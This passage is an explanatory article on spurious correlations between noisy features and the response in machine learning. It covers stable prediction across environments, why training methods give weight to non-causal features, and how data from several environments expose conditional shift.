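# Spurious correlations between noisy features and the response, and why they make predictions unstable across environments

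## What are noisy features, environments and unstable predictions?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a model's input and the quantity it predicts that holds in some settings but not in others. The usual example is a program that learns to recognise dogs from photographs in which most of the dogs are standing on grass. *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* (Kuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) classes ears, noses and legs as features that help show whether a photograph contains a dog, whichever collection it comes from. Grass, however, predicts "dog" well only if most of the dogs in the collection happen to be on it. A program that learns partly from the grass can score well on similar photographs, but then miss dogs on sofas or mistake sheep in a meadow for dogs.

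*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) measures this effect using about 152,000 pictures, generated by a text-to-image model, of four dog breeds against six kinds of background. In one training set, 97% of each breed appeared against its own background, with bulldogs in a desert, dachshunds in a jungle, labradors on dirt and corgis in snow. The other 3% of each breed were on a beach. The test pictures swapped the backgrounds, so that every bulldog was on dirt and every labrador in a desert. After ordinary training, a small image network called ResNet18 named the right breed in 72% of the test pictures. It was right on 66% of the hardest set of this type, and on 47% in a harder design where pairs of breeds trade pairs of backgrounds. Guessing would give 25%, so the network had learned something about dogs, but its mistakes suggested that it also relied on the backgrounds.

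Dogs on grass are a teaching example, and other pairings of object and background can reduce a classifier's accuracy far more. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted objects cut from photographs onto eight kinds of background and compared the results with the same objects on plain grey. Averaged over 20 image classifiers, accuracy on dogs changed by at most about two percentage points, and grass made almost no difference. Accuracy fell by 51 points for aeroplanes in front of buildings, 24 for cats on grass and 21 for trucks at sea.

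### Features, response and environment

The response, $Y$, is the quantity to be predicted, such as whether a dog is present, whether someone is ill, or someone's income next year. The features, $X$, are the inputs a model uses to predict it. *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) defines an environment as a joint distribution of the two, $P_{XY}$, which fixes how often each combination of features and response occurs. In practice, an environment is a place, a period or a way of collecting data. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes anything that can change the characteristics of the data, such as time, region, institution, policy or measuring device.

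The differences between environments can be trivial, and hospitals are a good example. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, recount a 2018 study of networks that detected pneumonia from chest X-rays at three American hospitals. One network had learned to detect the metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put it in slightly different places, so its position was a clue to how common pneumonia was among the patients.

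Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Given $n$ training examples and a loss $\ell$ that grows with the size of a mistake, it picks the model $f$ with the smallest average loss:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

If the examples come from several environments, ERM pools them. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) notes a good reason to use ERM, which is that it comes with a bound on the error on new data when those data follow the training distribution. But nothing in the formula separates ears from grass. A model can use any feature that lowers the average loss, and how much weight it ends up giving the grass depends on the model and the data. The usual check won't reveal this problem. If a hospital sets aside a random tenth of its records for testing, those records contain the same accidental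 patterns as the other nine tenths, and Lin and colleagues conclude that random splitting cannot show whether a rule will still work elsewhere.

Two kinds of change between environments need separate names. Write $s$ for the environment of the training data and $t$ for the one where the model goes to work. Under covariate shift the features have a different distribution but mean the same thing:

$$P_s(X) \neq P_t(X), \qquad P_s(Y \mid X) = P_t(Y \mid X).$$

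A second hospital might have older patients than the first, but patients of the same age with the same test results fall ill at the same rate in both. Under conditional shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ itself differs, so patients with identical records have different risks at the two hospitals, perhaps because the second laboratory calibrates its machines differently. Some writers call this concept shift. The terms are not standardized. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, uses "conditional shift" for a change in $P(X \mid Y)$, the distribution of the features within each class.

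### Stable features and noisy features

Kuang and colleagues in 2018 divided the features into two groups, $X = \{S, V\}$. The stable features $S$ are the ears and noses. The noisy features $V$ are everything else, the grass included. The person building the model need not know which feature belongs where. What defines the division is an assumption about every environment $e$ under consideration:

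$$P(Y^e = y \mid S^e = s, V^e = v) = P(Y^e = y \mid S^e = s) = P(y \mid s).$$

This line contains two claims. The first is that $V$ adds no information about $Y$ once $S$ is known. If the ears, nose and legs are all in view, the grass doesn't help determine whether the animal is a dog. The second is that the link between $S$ and $Y$ is the same in every environment, which is why the last term has no $e$. (Strictly, $S$ should be the smallest group of features for which this holds, since moving a patch of grass from $V$ into $S$ would leave the equation true.) A later paper, *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), makes a weaker assumption. Only the average of $Y$ given the features has to stay the same across environments, so the scatter around that average may differ.

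The assumption puts a tight limit on how environments can differ. Any joint distribution factors into the distribution of the features and the distribution of the response given the features, so

$$P(X^e, Y^e) = P(Y^e \mid S^e, V^e)\,P(S^e, V^e) = P(y \mid s)\,P(S^e, V^e).$$

The factor $P(y \mid s)$ is the same in all environments, so two environments that differ must differ in $P(S^e, V^e)$, the joint distribution of stable and noisy features. This argument is the entire proof of a theorem in *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction*. For example, the share of dog pictures can change from one album to the next, but only because the share of pictures showing dogs' ears and noses changes.

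Taken over all the features together, this is covariate shift, since $P(Y \mid X)$ never moves. Looked at through the grass alone, it is not. The chance of a dog given the background is an average over the stable features that go with that background,

$$P_e(y \mid v) = \sum_s P(y \mid s)\,P_e(s \mid v),$$

and the weights $P_e(s \mid v)$ are free to change. Suppose that half the pictures in each of two albums show a dog. In a country album there is grass behind 90% of the dogs and 10% of the other subjects. In a city album there is grass behind 20% of the dogs and 40% of the rest. A grassy picture contains a dog nine times in ten in the country and one time in three in the city. The rule "grass means dog" is right for 90% of the country pictures and 40% of the city ones, while a rule that goes by ears and noses does equally well in both. Nothing about dogs has changed, only which backgrounds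 they keep company with.

Kuang and colleagues draw three diagrams that fit the assumption. Each has an arrow from $S$ to $Y$ and none from $V$ to $Y$, but they differ in how $S$ and $V$ are related.

- $S$ and $V$ are independent. In the simulated data for this case, every feature is a separate draw from a normal distribution, turned into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. Here $V$ has no correlation with $Y$ until something in the collection of the data creates one.
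- $S$ causes $V$. Each simulated noisy feature is the sum of two neighbouring stable features and some random noise, again cut to 0 or 1. Birds supply a natural example: a bird with webbed feet tends to live on water, so its body helps to determine the background of its photograph.
- $V$ causes $S$. The simulation runs the other way, and the stable features are sums of noisy ones. A district might shape what people eat, and diet their risk of a disease. If diet is on record, the district adds nothing.

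In the last diagram, the district affects disease by changing diets, but it has no direct effect, meaning one that remains when the stable features are held fixed. Papers in this line of work often describe noisy features as having no causal effect on the response, which is inaccurate here because an indirect effect is still causal.

The assumption behind all of this can be false. Kuang and colleagues describe the standard case, in which some unrecorded influence on the response is associated with $V$. $V$ is then informative even when $S$ is known, and how informative it is differs between environments. In one experiment, they deliberately violate the assumption by selecting samples according to whether $V$ agrees with $Y$. The link between $S$ and $Y$ may also change. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, argue that requiring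 the whole conditional distribution of the response to stay the same is often too strict, and require only part of it to do so.

### What "noisy" and "spurious" mean here

The word "noisy" can be misleading here, because in most of statistics a noisy variable is one measured with error. A noisy feature in the present sense, such as the grass, may be recorded perfectly, while a stable feature may be recorded badly. Lin and colleagues separate measurement error from stability in their notation. Measurement noise is a term in their equation for how a patient's true state becomes a hospital record, and whether that record predicts equally well in another hospital is a separate question.

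Noisy features go by several other names with much the same meaning. The 2020 paper by Kuang and colleagues on misspecified models calls $V$ the unstable features, which is a better name. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) divides features into invariant and spurious ones, and Lynch and colleagues use the term correlated, non-causal features. "Shortcut" is also common, though *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the terminology, reserves it for cases where a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. In that usage a shortcut is a property of the model, so a dataset can be full of grass without any particular model relying on it.

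The word "spurious" is also misleading because a spurious correlation can be real. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds, and taking more photographs would not change that. The survey calls correlations of this type world-induced, and distinguishes them from sampling-induced ones, which come from the way somebody assembled the data, as when only the photographers of waterbirds sign their pictures. Both types can be strong and statistically beyond doubt in the training set. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), an influential paper on learning from several environments, describes the correlation between cows and green backgrounds as strong but varying, and it is spurious because it varies.

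Statisticians traditionally use "spurious correlation" to mean something else: a correlation without causation, due to coincidence or a common cause. In an example from Bell and Wang, the range of the tides correlates with how bright the nights are because both follow the phases of the moon. Changing the tides would not brighten the sky, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is dependable enough to predict tides from moonlight fairly well. Some authors make the two meanings agree by definition. The lecture notes *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) present the option of calling correlations causal if they hold in both training and use, and spurious otherwise. This is convenient, but it would make the correlation between tides and moonlight causal, which is a reason not to read too much into the word "causal" there.

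Machine-learning papers use the term "spurious correlation" even more loosely. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it fails to generalise to unseen data, which is close to the sense used here. Bell and Wang rightly object that these papers rarely specify which unseen data. No correlation holds under every possible distribution, so a feature is stable or noisy only relative to some set of environments. For example, grass might be a stable predictor of dogs for a company whose cameras are all in the same park.

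### Average error and stability error

To compare models over a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$, Kuang and colleagues compute a model's error on the data $D^e$ from each one and then take the mean and the standard deviation:

$$\text{Average error} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \text{Error}(D^e),$$

$$\text{Stability error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|-1}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}}\big(\text{Error}(D^e) - \text{Average error}\big)^2}.$$

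Here $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. A small stability error means that the model performs about the same in every environment, whether well or badly. The two hypothetical models below have the same average error over four environments, the first of which resembles the training data.

| | Env. 1 | Env. 2 | Env. 3 | Env. 4 | Average error | Stability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
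| Model A | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.158 |

Anyone who tested only in the first environment would choose model B, which performs much better there, but model A performs better in the fourth. The average alone does not distinguish the two models.

Stability error isn't useful on its own either, because a model that guesses at random in every environment has a low stability error. Kuang and colleagues define the stable prediction problem as training in a single environment to achieve both a small average error and a small stability error across unseen environments. They tune their models by minimising the average error plus five times the stability error, which gives 0.28 for model A and 0.99 for model B. Someone who cared more about typical performance would choose a factor smaller than five.

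Even a perfect model of $P(y \mid s)$ will usually have a nonzero stability error. Some cases, such as a dog half hidden behind a sofa, are harder than others to predict from their stable features alone. An environment with more of these cases will produce more errors, however the model uses the background.

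## Why does a model give weight to a feature that does not determine the response?

If $P(Y \mid S, V) = P(Y \mid S)$, the best possible predictor depends on $S$ alone. For squared error, it is the average response given $S$, $E(Y \mid S)$. A learner would give $V$ no weight if it could express this function, had unlimited data and minimised only its average error. This holds even in an album with grass behind nearly every dog, so it is puzzling that models use the grass.

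Real training rarely meets those conditions. The model may be misspecified, meaning that it cannot express the link between $S$ and $Y$. Training often includes regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, and the data are always limited. In neural networks, gradient descent can also give weight to a noisy feature early and take a very long time to remove it.

### A missing term in the model

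In their 2020 paper on misspecified models, Kuang and colleagues suppose that the response is

$$Y = S\beta_S + g(S) + V\beta_V + \varepsilon, \qquad \beta_V = 0.$$

Here $g(S)$ collects the curves and interactions, such as the product of two stable features, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that is independent of the features. An analyst who doesn't know about $g(S)$ fits a linear model in $S$ and $V$ by least squares. At the minimum, the residuals are uncorrelated with every feature in the model, so for $V$

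$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n V_i^T\big(Y_i - S_i\hat\beta_S - V_i\hat\beta_V\big) = 0.$$

Substituting the true formula for $Y_i$ and solving for $\hat\beta_V$ gives the first equation below, and the same steps for $S$ give the second. Both leave out a noise term that vanishes as $n$ grows.

$$\hat\beta_V = \beta_V + \Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum V_i^TV_i\Big)^{-1}\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum V_i^Tg(S_i)\Big) + \Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum V_i^TV_i\Big)^{-1}\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum V_i^TS_i\Big)(\beta_S-\hat\beta_S)$$

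$$\hat\beta_S = \beta_S + \Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum S_i^TS_i\Big)^{-1}\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum S_i^Tg(S_i)\Big) + \Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum S_i^TS_i\Big)^{-1}\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum S_i^TV_i\Big)(\beta_V-\hat\beta_V)$$

The middle term of the first equation is the slope from a regression of $g(S)$ on $V$, so $V$ gets weight to the extent that it can substitute for what the model lacks. Through the last term, any error in the stable coefficients also affects the weight on $V$.

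Kuang and colleagues write that a correlation of $V$ with either $g(S)$ or $S$ will bias the estimate, but if $g(S)$ is zero, the true coefficients solve both equations however strongly $V$ correlates with $S$ (short of exact collinearity). If $g(S)$ is not zero, a correlation between $V$ and $S$ can bias the estimate even when $V$ is uncorrelated with $g(S)$, because the coefficients on $S$ absorb part of the missing term and the coefficient on $V$ then compensates for their errors.

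More data won't remove this bias. The averages in the equations converge to $E(V^Tg(S))$ and $E(V^TS)$ in the training environment, and these expectations can differ in another environment.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Let $S$ be standard normal, $Y = S^2$, and $V = c(S^2 - 1)$ plus noise with variance 1, where $c$ depends on the environment. $Y$ is a function of $S$ everywhere, so $V$ is a noisy feature. The model has an intercept and is linear in $S$ and $V$. Since $S$ has no linear correlation with $S^2$, its slope is zero. The slope on $V$ is

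$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V, Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)} = \frac{2c}{2c^2+1},$$

because $S^2$ has variance 2. Training with $c = 1$ gives a slope of 2/3, and the model predicts $1 + \tfrac{2}{3}V$. If $c$ is $-1$ when the model goes to work, $V$ falls whenever $S^2$ rises and the predictions move the wrong way. The mean squared error is then $2\,(1 + \tfrac{2}{3})^2 + \tfrac{4}{9} = 6$.

| Features in the model, trained at $c = 1$ | Error at $c = 1$ | Error at $c = -1$ |
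|---|---|---|
| $S$ and $V$ | 0.67 | 6 |
| $S$ only | 2 | 2 |
| $S$, $S^2$ and $V$ | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who tested only at $c = 1$ would keep $V$, since it cuts the error by two thirds. Leaving $V$ out makes the error the same in both environments, but the predictions are poor in both. Adding $S^2$ solves the problem completely. Least squares then gives $V$ a weight of zero, so nobody has to identify $V$ as noisy.

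Kuang and colleagues ran a larger simulation of the same kind, in which the response was linear apart from the product of three stable features. They fitted a linear model with ten features and added up the absolute coefficients on the noisy ones, which should have been zero. The total barely changed with sample size, from 0.331 with 1,000 samples to 0.338 with 4,000. It depended much more on how strongly sample selection correlated a noisy feature with the response, rising from 0.243 under the weakest selection they tried to 0.441 under the strongest.

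A classifier that is too small for its task can also rely on a noisy feature. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) varied the complexity of the boundary that the stable features required. Models of a fixed size relied more on the noisy feature as the boundary became more complex, and larger models were more robust at the same level of complexity.

### Penalties and limited data

Regularisation can give $V$ weight even when the model is correct. Suppose that $Y = S_1 + S_2$, where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are independent with variance 1, and that $V = S_1 + S_2$ plus independent noise with variance 0.1. Ordinary least squares finds the true coefficients, which are 1 for $S_1$ and $S_2$ and 0 for $V$. The lasso minimises the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. It gives weight to $V$ because $V$ predicts $Y$ nearly as well as $S_1$ and $S_2$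 together, but with one coefficient instead of two, which roughly halves the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and unlimited data, the lasso gives 0.5 to $V$ and 0.45 to each stable feature. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.18, the stable features drop out and $V$ has a coefficient of about 0.9.

Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, so spreading the weight over correlated features lowers the penalty. In this example, with $\lambda = 0.1$, it gives each of the three features a weight of 0.48.

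The lasso can also worsen an existing misspecification. Any stable feature it drops becomes another missing term, as Kuang and colleagues pointed out in 2018, and the coefficients on the remaining features then depend on how they covary with the dropped ones. In the 2020 simulations, however, the original missing term caused most of the problem, and the lasso added only a little. With ten features and 2,000 samples, the total weight on the noisy features was 0.332 for least squares and 0.334 for the lasso. With 40 features and a slightly weaker selection, the weight was 0.661 for least squares and 0.684 for the lasso, and the stability errors were 0.138 and 0.148 respectively.

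Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed ridge regression for a correct linear model with many features. To measure reliance on $V$, they replace the stable features of each example with an independent draw, and compute the covariance $\mathcal{C}$ between the model's new prediction and the original response. A model that ignores $V$ has $\mathcal{C} = 0$. Without a penalty, the fitted coefficients are

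$$\hat\theta = \theta^* + (Z^TZ)^{-1}Z^T\varepsilon,$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the true coefficients and $Z$ the training features. The second term is the effect of limited data. In any one sample $V$ will get some weight by accident, but the accidents average out to zero.

A ridge penalty can cause a model to give weight to noisy features that do not determine the response. Bombari and Mondelli measure this reliance by $\mathcal{C}$. They prove that, given enough samples per feature and uncorrelated stable features of equal variance, $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and still increasing with $\lambda$ at the penalty that minimizes error on new data from the training environment. Tuning $\lambda$ on held-out data from the same environment therefore tends to select a model that uses the noisy features. Their bounds allow greater reliance when the noisy features $V$ correlate strongly with the stable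 features $S$, and when $V$ varies mostly along a few directions, as a plain blue background does.

They also show that a large model can behave as if it had a penalty when nobody has set one. Their example is a wide two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer. With $\lambda = 0$, its predictions approach those of ridge regression with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2},$$

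where $2d$ is the number of input features, $n$ the number of samples, and $\tilde\mu^2/\mu_1^2$ the size of the nonlinear part of the activation function relative to the linear part. The common tanh activation gave a hidden penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on $V$. A nearly linear activation gave 0.005 and almost no reliance. This may seem to contradict the finding that larger models are more robust, but the two results concern different problems. Extra capacity helps a model that was too small to express the stable relation, and it can hurt one that already could.

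### Geometric and statistical skew

The explanations so far leave out a common case, in which the stable feature determines the label perfectly and the classifier can easily express the rule. A cow's shape is enough to distinguish it from a camel, yet image classifiers also use the grass and sand in the background. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for the causes using deliberately easy tasks. In these tasks, a straight boundary in the stable features separates the classes, $V$ takes only two values, and $V$ is independent of $S$ within each class.

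The first cause Nagarajan and colleagues identify, geometric skew, concerns the max-margin classifier, which is the linear classifier with the smallest weight norm that gets every training example right by a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent on the usual classification losses approaches this classifier if training continues long enough. On handwritten digits, they observed that the norm grows with the number of training examples, probably because larger datasets contain more hard cases. Suppose cows on grass and camels on sand form a large majority of the training examples, and the reverse pairings form a small minority. Classifying only the minority by shape then takes much smaller weights than classifying every example by shape. The max-margin classifier therefore relies on background for the majority and uses a modest amount of shape to get the minority right.

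Let $r$ be the norm needed for the minority alone divided by the norm needed for all the examples, both using only stable features. If $V = \pm 1$, the weight on $V$ satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_V \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

At $r = 0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, so the model misclassifies an example whose margin was 1. At $r = 0.9$, the weight is at most 0.11.

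Statistical skew arises from the way gradient descent gets to its solution. Take the simplest version of the task, with $S = Y$, both equal to 1 or $-1$, and $V$ equal to $Y$ in a share $p$ of the examples. There is no geometric skew here, and the max-margin classifier ignores $V$. But the first step of gradient descent pushes the weight on $S$ by an amount proportional to 1 and the weight on $V$ by an amount proportional to $2p - 1$. As the loss falls the gradients shrink, so later steps are slow to correct the early mistake. Under the exponential loss $e^{-Yf}$, where $f$ is the model's output, the weight on $V$ stops moving when the pulls of the majority and the minority cancel:

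$$p\,e^{-w_V} = (1-p)\,e^{w_V} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The weight on $S$ keeps growing, but only logarithmically with the training time $t$. With $p = 0.9$, it takes about 100,000 units of time before the weight on $V$ is a tenth of the weight on $S$, and about six billion before it is a twentieth. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar $1/\ln t$ rate for all their easy tasks without geometric skew.

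In this toy problem, the leftover weight on $V$ causes errors when $V$ changes sign and also becomes larger than it was in training. If $V$ only changes sign, the weight is harmless because $S$ still outweighs $V$.

"Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" tests statistical skew by itself, using two copies of a set of images. The noisy feature matches the label in one copy and is reversed in the other. The matching images are then duplicated until they outnumber the reversed ones ten to one. Duplication leaves the geometry of the data unchanged, but networks trained with the duplicates were less robust to changes in the noisy feature than networks trained without them, both for digits and for small photographs. For linear classifiers on these easy tasks, the paper's theorems imply that the two skews are the only causes of failure. The paper does not extend this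 result to deep networks on realistic data.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give a more damaging example in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 samples with 300 features. One feature equals the label. Another is a noisy feature that is ten times as large as the first and agrees with the label 90% of the time in the training data. The rest are random numbers. The classifier got every training example right. In the test data, the noisy feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, and the classifier got fewer than 40% of the examples right.

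Because the noisy feature is so large, a small weight on it classifies most of the training set. The classifier fits the remaining hundred or so examples by memorising their random numbers, which doesn't help on new data. This happened with fewer weights than samples, so the problem doesn't require an oversized model. Puli and colleagues attribute it to maximising the margin, and prove that in the same setting a linear classifier with equal margins on all the training examples uses only the stable feature. Losses they designed to discourage very large margins reduced reliance on noisy features in image and text tasks, which supports their explanation.

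### The preference for simple features

The stable feature in these examples is as simple as the noisy one, but in photographs it is usually harder to learn, since recognising a cow's shape takes more computation than recognising green. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. They trained networks on data with one feature that needed a single piece and dozens that needed several. The networks used only the simplest feature, and scrambling all the others made no difference to the predictions. When the simple feature was absent, the networks learned the complex ones without difficulty.

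The networks relied on the simple feature even when a complex one would have given higher accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy and each complex feature could give 100%. The networks reached about 95%, and their accuracy fell to chance when Shah and colleagues scrambled the simple feature. Shah and colleagues also joined pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 to photographs of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to identify the label. Four standard image networks did not use the photographs, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

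Later work suggests that the networks did not completely ignore the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisited the digits and vehicles and found that the strongest components of the trained networks do respond to the photographs. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) reached a related conclusion using artificial features made from strings of bits. The network learned the stable feature more slowly when the noisy feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. But with unlimited new examples, it eventually learned the stable feature perfectly, even when the two features agreed 99% of the time. Separate groups of neurons handled the two features, and the network retained the noisy one after learning the stable one.

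*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves how this delay arises in a two-layer network. The inputs are $d$ values of 1 or $-1$, and the response is $Y = -x_1x_2$. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ correlates with $Y$ individually, so the network has to learn their product. A third input, $x_3$, equals $Y$ in a fraction $p$ of the examples. Because $x_3$ correlates with $Y$ directly, gradient descent can begin learning it immediately. The weights for the product and for $x_3$ both grow geometrically, but those for $x_3$ have a head start by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$.

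Learning $x_3$ first then slows the network's learning of the product. Once the network uses $x_3$ to classify the majority examples confidently, their gradients become exponentially small and provide little signal for learning the product. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the minority share shrinks fast enough as $d$ grows, the network still relies on $x_3$ at a point in training when it would have learned the product if $x_3$ were absent. Its accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority.

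The evidence for a fixed minority share consists of simulations and a simplified analysis of a single neuron, without a full proof. In that analysis, the weight for the product grows at the rate $2p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of examples that agree with the noisy feature. The rate is 0.40 when 10% of the examples contradict the noisy feature and 0.09 when 1% do, so a few more counterexamples can greatly shorten training.

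How quickly a network learns a feature depends on the feature's strength as well as its complexity. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a linearised network learns the noisy feature faster than the stable one at first if $\beta_V(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_S$. Here $\beta_V$ and $\beta_S$ are the strengths of the noisy and stable features, and $\alpha$ reflects how often the noisy feature agrees with the label. The optimiser also affects which feature the network relies on. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, on data like those of Qiu and colleagues. Networks trained with plain gradient descent relied heavily on the simple noisy feature, while those trained with Adam learned more of the stable one and were more accurate on the test data.

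How much data it takes to overcome the preference is the subject of Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as data compression, where the total cost of a model is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on $N$ examples. Let $L_S$ and $L_V$ be the description lengths of a stable and a noisy model, and $D_S$ and $D_V$ their excess costs per example. If the stable model is longer but predicts better, it becomes the cheaper one when

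$$N > \frac{L_S - L_V}{D_V - D_S}.$$

For instance, a stable model that takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example gives a shorter total description only when there are more than 20,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with colours that correlated with the label. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976, although the switch was gradual.

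The same reasoning implies that more data can also make a model less stable. In a second set of tests, the images carried small watermarks from a large bank of patterns that differed between environments. The digits did not fully predict the label, and the watermarks added information about $Y$, contrary to the assumption that $P(Y \mid S, V) = P(Y \mid S)$. With moderate amounts of data, memorising the patterns wasn't worthwhile, so the networks relied on the digits. With more data they switched to the watermarks, which would not help in a new environment with different patterns.

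## How does P(Y given features, environment) reveal an unstable correlation?

Data from two or more environments can expose an unstable feature such as the watermarks in the last experiment. Choose a set of features $A$, treat the environment $E$ as one more variable, and ask whether $P(Y \mid A, E)$ depends on $E$. If it does not, then

$$Y \perp E \mid A,$$

which means that $Y$ is independent of $E$ given $A$. Someone who knows $A$ then learns nothing more about the response by finding out which hospital or year a record comes from. If $P(Y \mid A, E)$ does depend on $E$, the probabilities that a model learns from $A$ in one environment will be wrong in another.

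### An example with two bits

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. It simplifies a task from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, in which handwritten digits are red or green and the colour correlates with the label. The response $Y$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The stable feature $S$ (the shape of the digit) agrees with $Y$ 75% of the time in every environment. The noisy feature $V$ (the colour) agrees with $Y$ 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in another, and 10% in the test environment. The two features are independent given $Y$.

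Write $p_e$ for the share of cases in environment $e$ where $V$ agrees with $Y$. By Bayes' rule, when the two features disagree,

$$P_e(Y=1 \mid S=1, V=0) = \frac{0.75\,(1-p_e)}{0.75\,(1-p_e) + 0.25\,p_e}.$$

| | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P(Y=1 \mid S=1)$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $P(Y=1 \mid V=1)$ | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| $P(Y=1 \mid S=1, V=0)$ | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy of following $S$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
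| Accuracy of following $V$ | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The set $\{S\}$ passes the check, while $\{V\}$ and $\{S, V\}$ fail it. The two training environments are enough to show this without any test data.

Ordinary training pools the two environments, which hides the difference between them. The pooled estimate of $P(Y=1 \mid S=1, V=0)$ is 0.35, so the model's prediction matches $V$ whenever the features disagree. The model is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test environment, where its squared error is nearly twice that of a model that always predicts 0.5.

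In the last section's omitted-term example, $P(Y \mid S, V)$ was the same in every environment, and adding the missing term solved the problem. In the two-bit example, $P(Y \mid S, V)$ itself changes between environments. A model that fits the training data perfectly still relies on $V$, and neither a larger model nor more data from the same two environments would help.

Telling these cases apart depends on the choice of $A$. In the country and city albums, the check fails for grass alone but passes for grass, ears and noses together. A failure for a single feature may therefore reflect only a change in how the features occur together, so detecting a conditional shift requires checking all the recorded features together.

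### Where conditional shift comes from

A correlation can be unstable when the response causes the feature. Doctors prescribe antibiotics after diagnosing pneumonia, so a prescription predicts pneumonia well, but how well depends on the hospital's prescribing habits. The relation can also change when those habits stay the same. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) describes label shift, where $P(X \mid Y)$ is the same in both environments and only $P(Y)$ differs. Suppose that $Y$ causes $S$ in the two-bit example, and that the share of cases with $Y=1$ falls from a half to a tenth. $S$ still agrees with $Y$ 75% of the time in each class, but $P(Y=1 \mid S=1)$ falls from 0.75 to 0.25. So $S$ is stable in the original example only because half the cases have $Y=1$ in every environment.

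Selection on the response is another source. Let $r(x,y)$ be the probability that a record with features $x$ and response $y$ gets into the dataset. Among the selected records,

$$P(y \mid x, \text{selected}) = \frac{r(x,y)\,P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} r(x,y')\,P(y' \mid x)}.$$

If $r$ depends only on $x$, it cancels, and selection produces covariate shift. *TAFFY* simulates covariate shift this way, favouring examples close to a random point in feature space. Its other shift uses a separate point for each class, so $r$ also depends on $y$ and does not generally cancel.

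Selection alone can produce the two-bit example. Let $V$ be a coin flip independent of $Y$ and $S$. Keeping every record where $V$ and $Y$ agree, and one in nine of the others, gives exactly the first training environment. Keeping one in four of the others instead gives the second. The check on $P(Y \mid A, E)$ gives the same result whether $Y$ causes $V$ or somebody filtered the data, so it can detect a conditional shift but not identify its source.

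Unmeasured causes are probably the most common source in tables of data about people. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, split the causes of $Y$ into recorded ones, $C$, and unrecorded ones, $U$. The mechanism $P(Y \mid C, U)$ is the same everywhere, but a model that has only $C$ averages over $U$:

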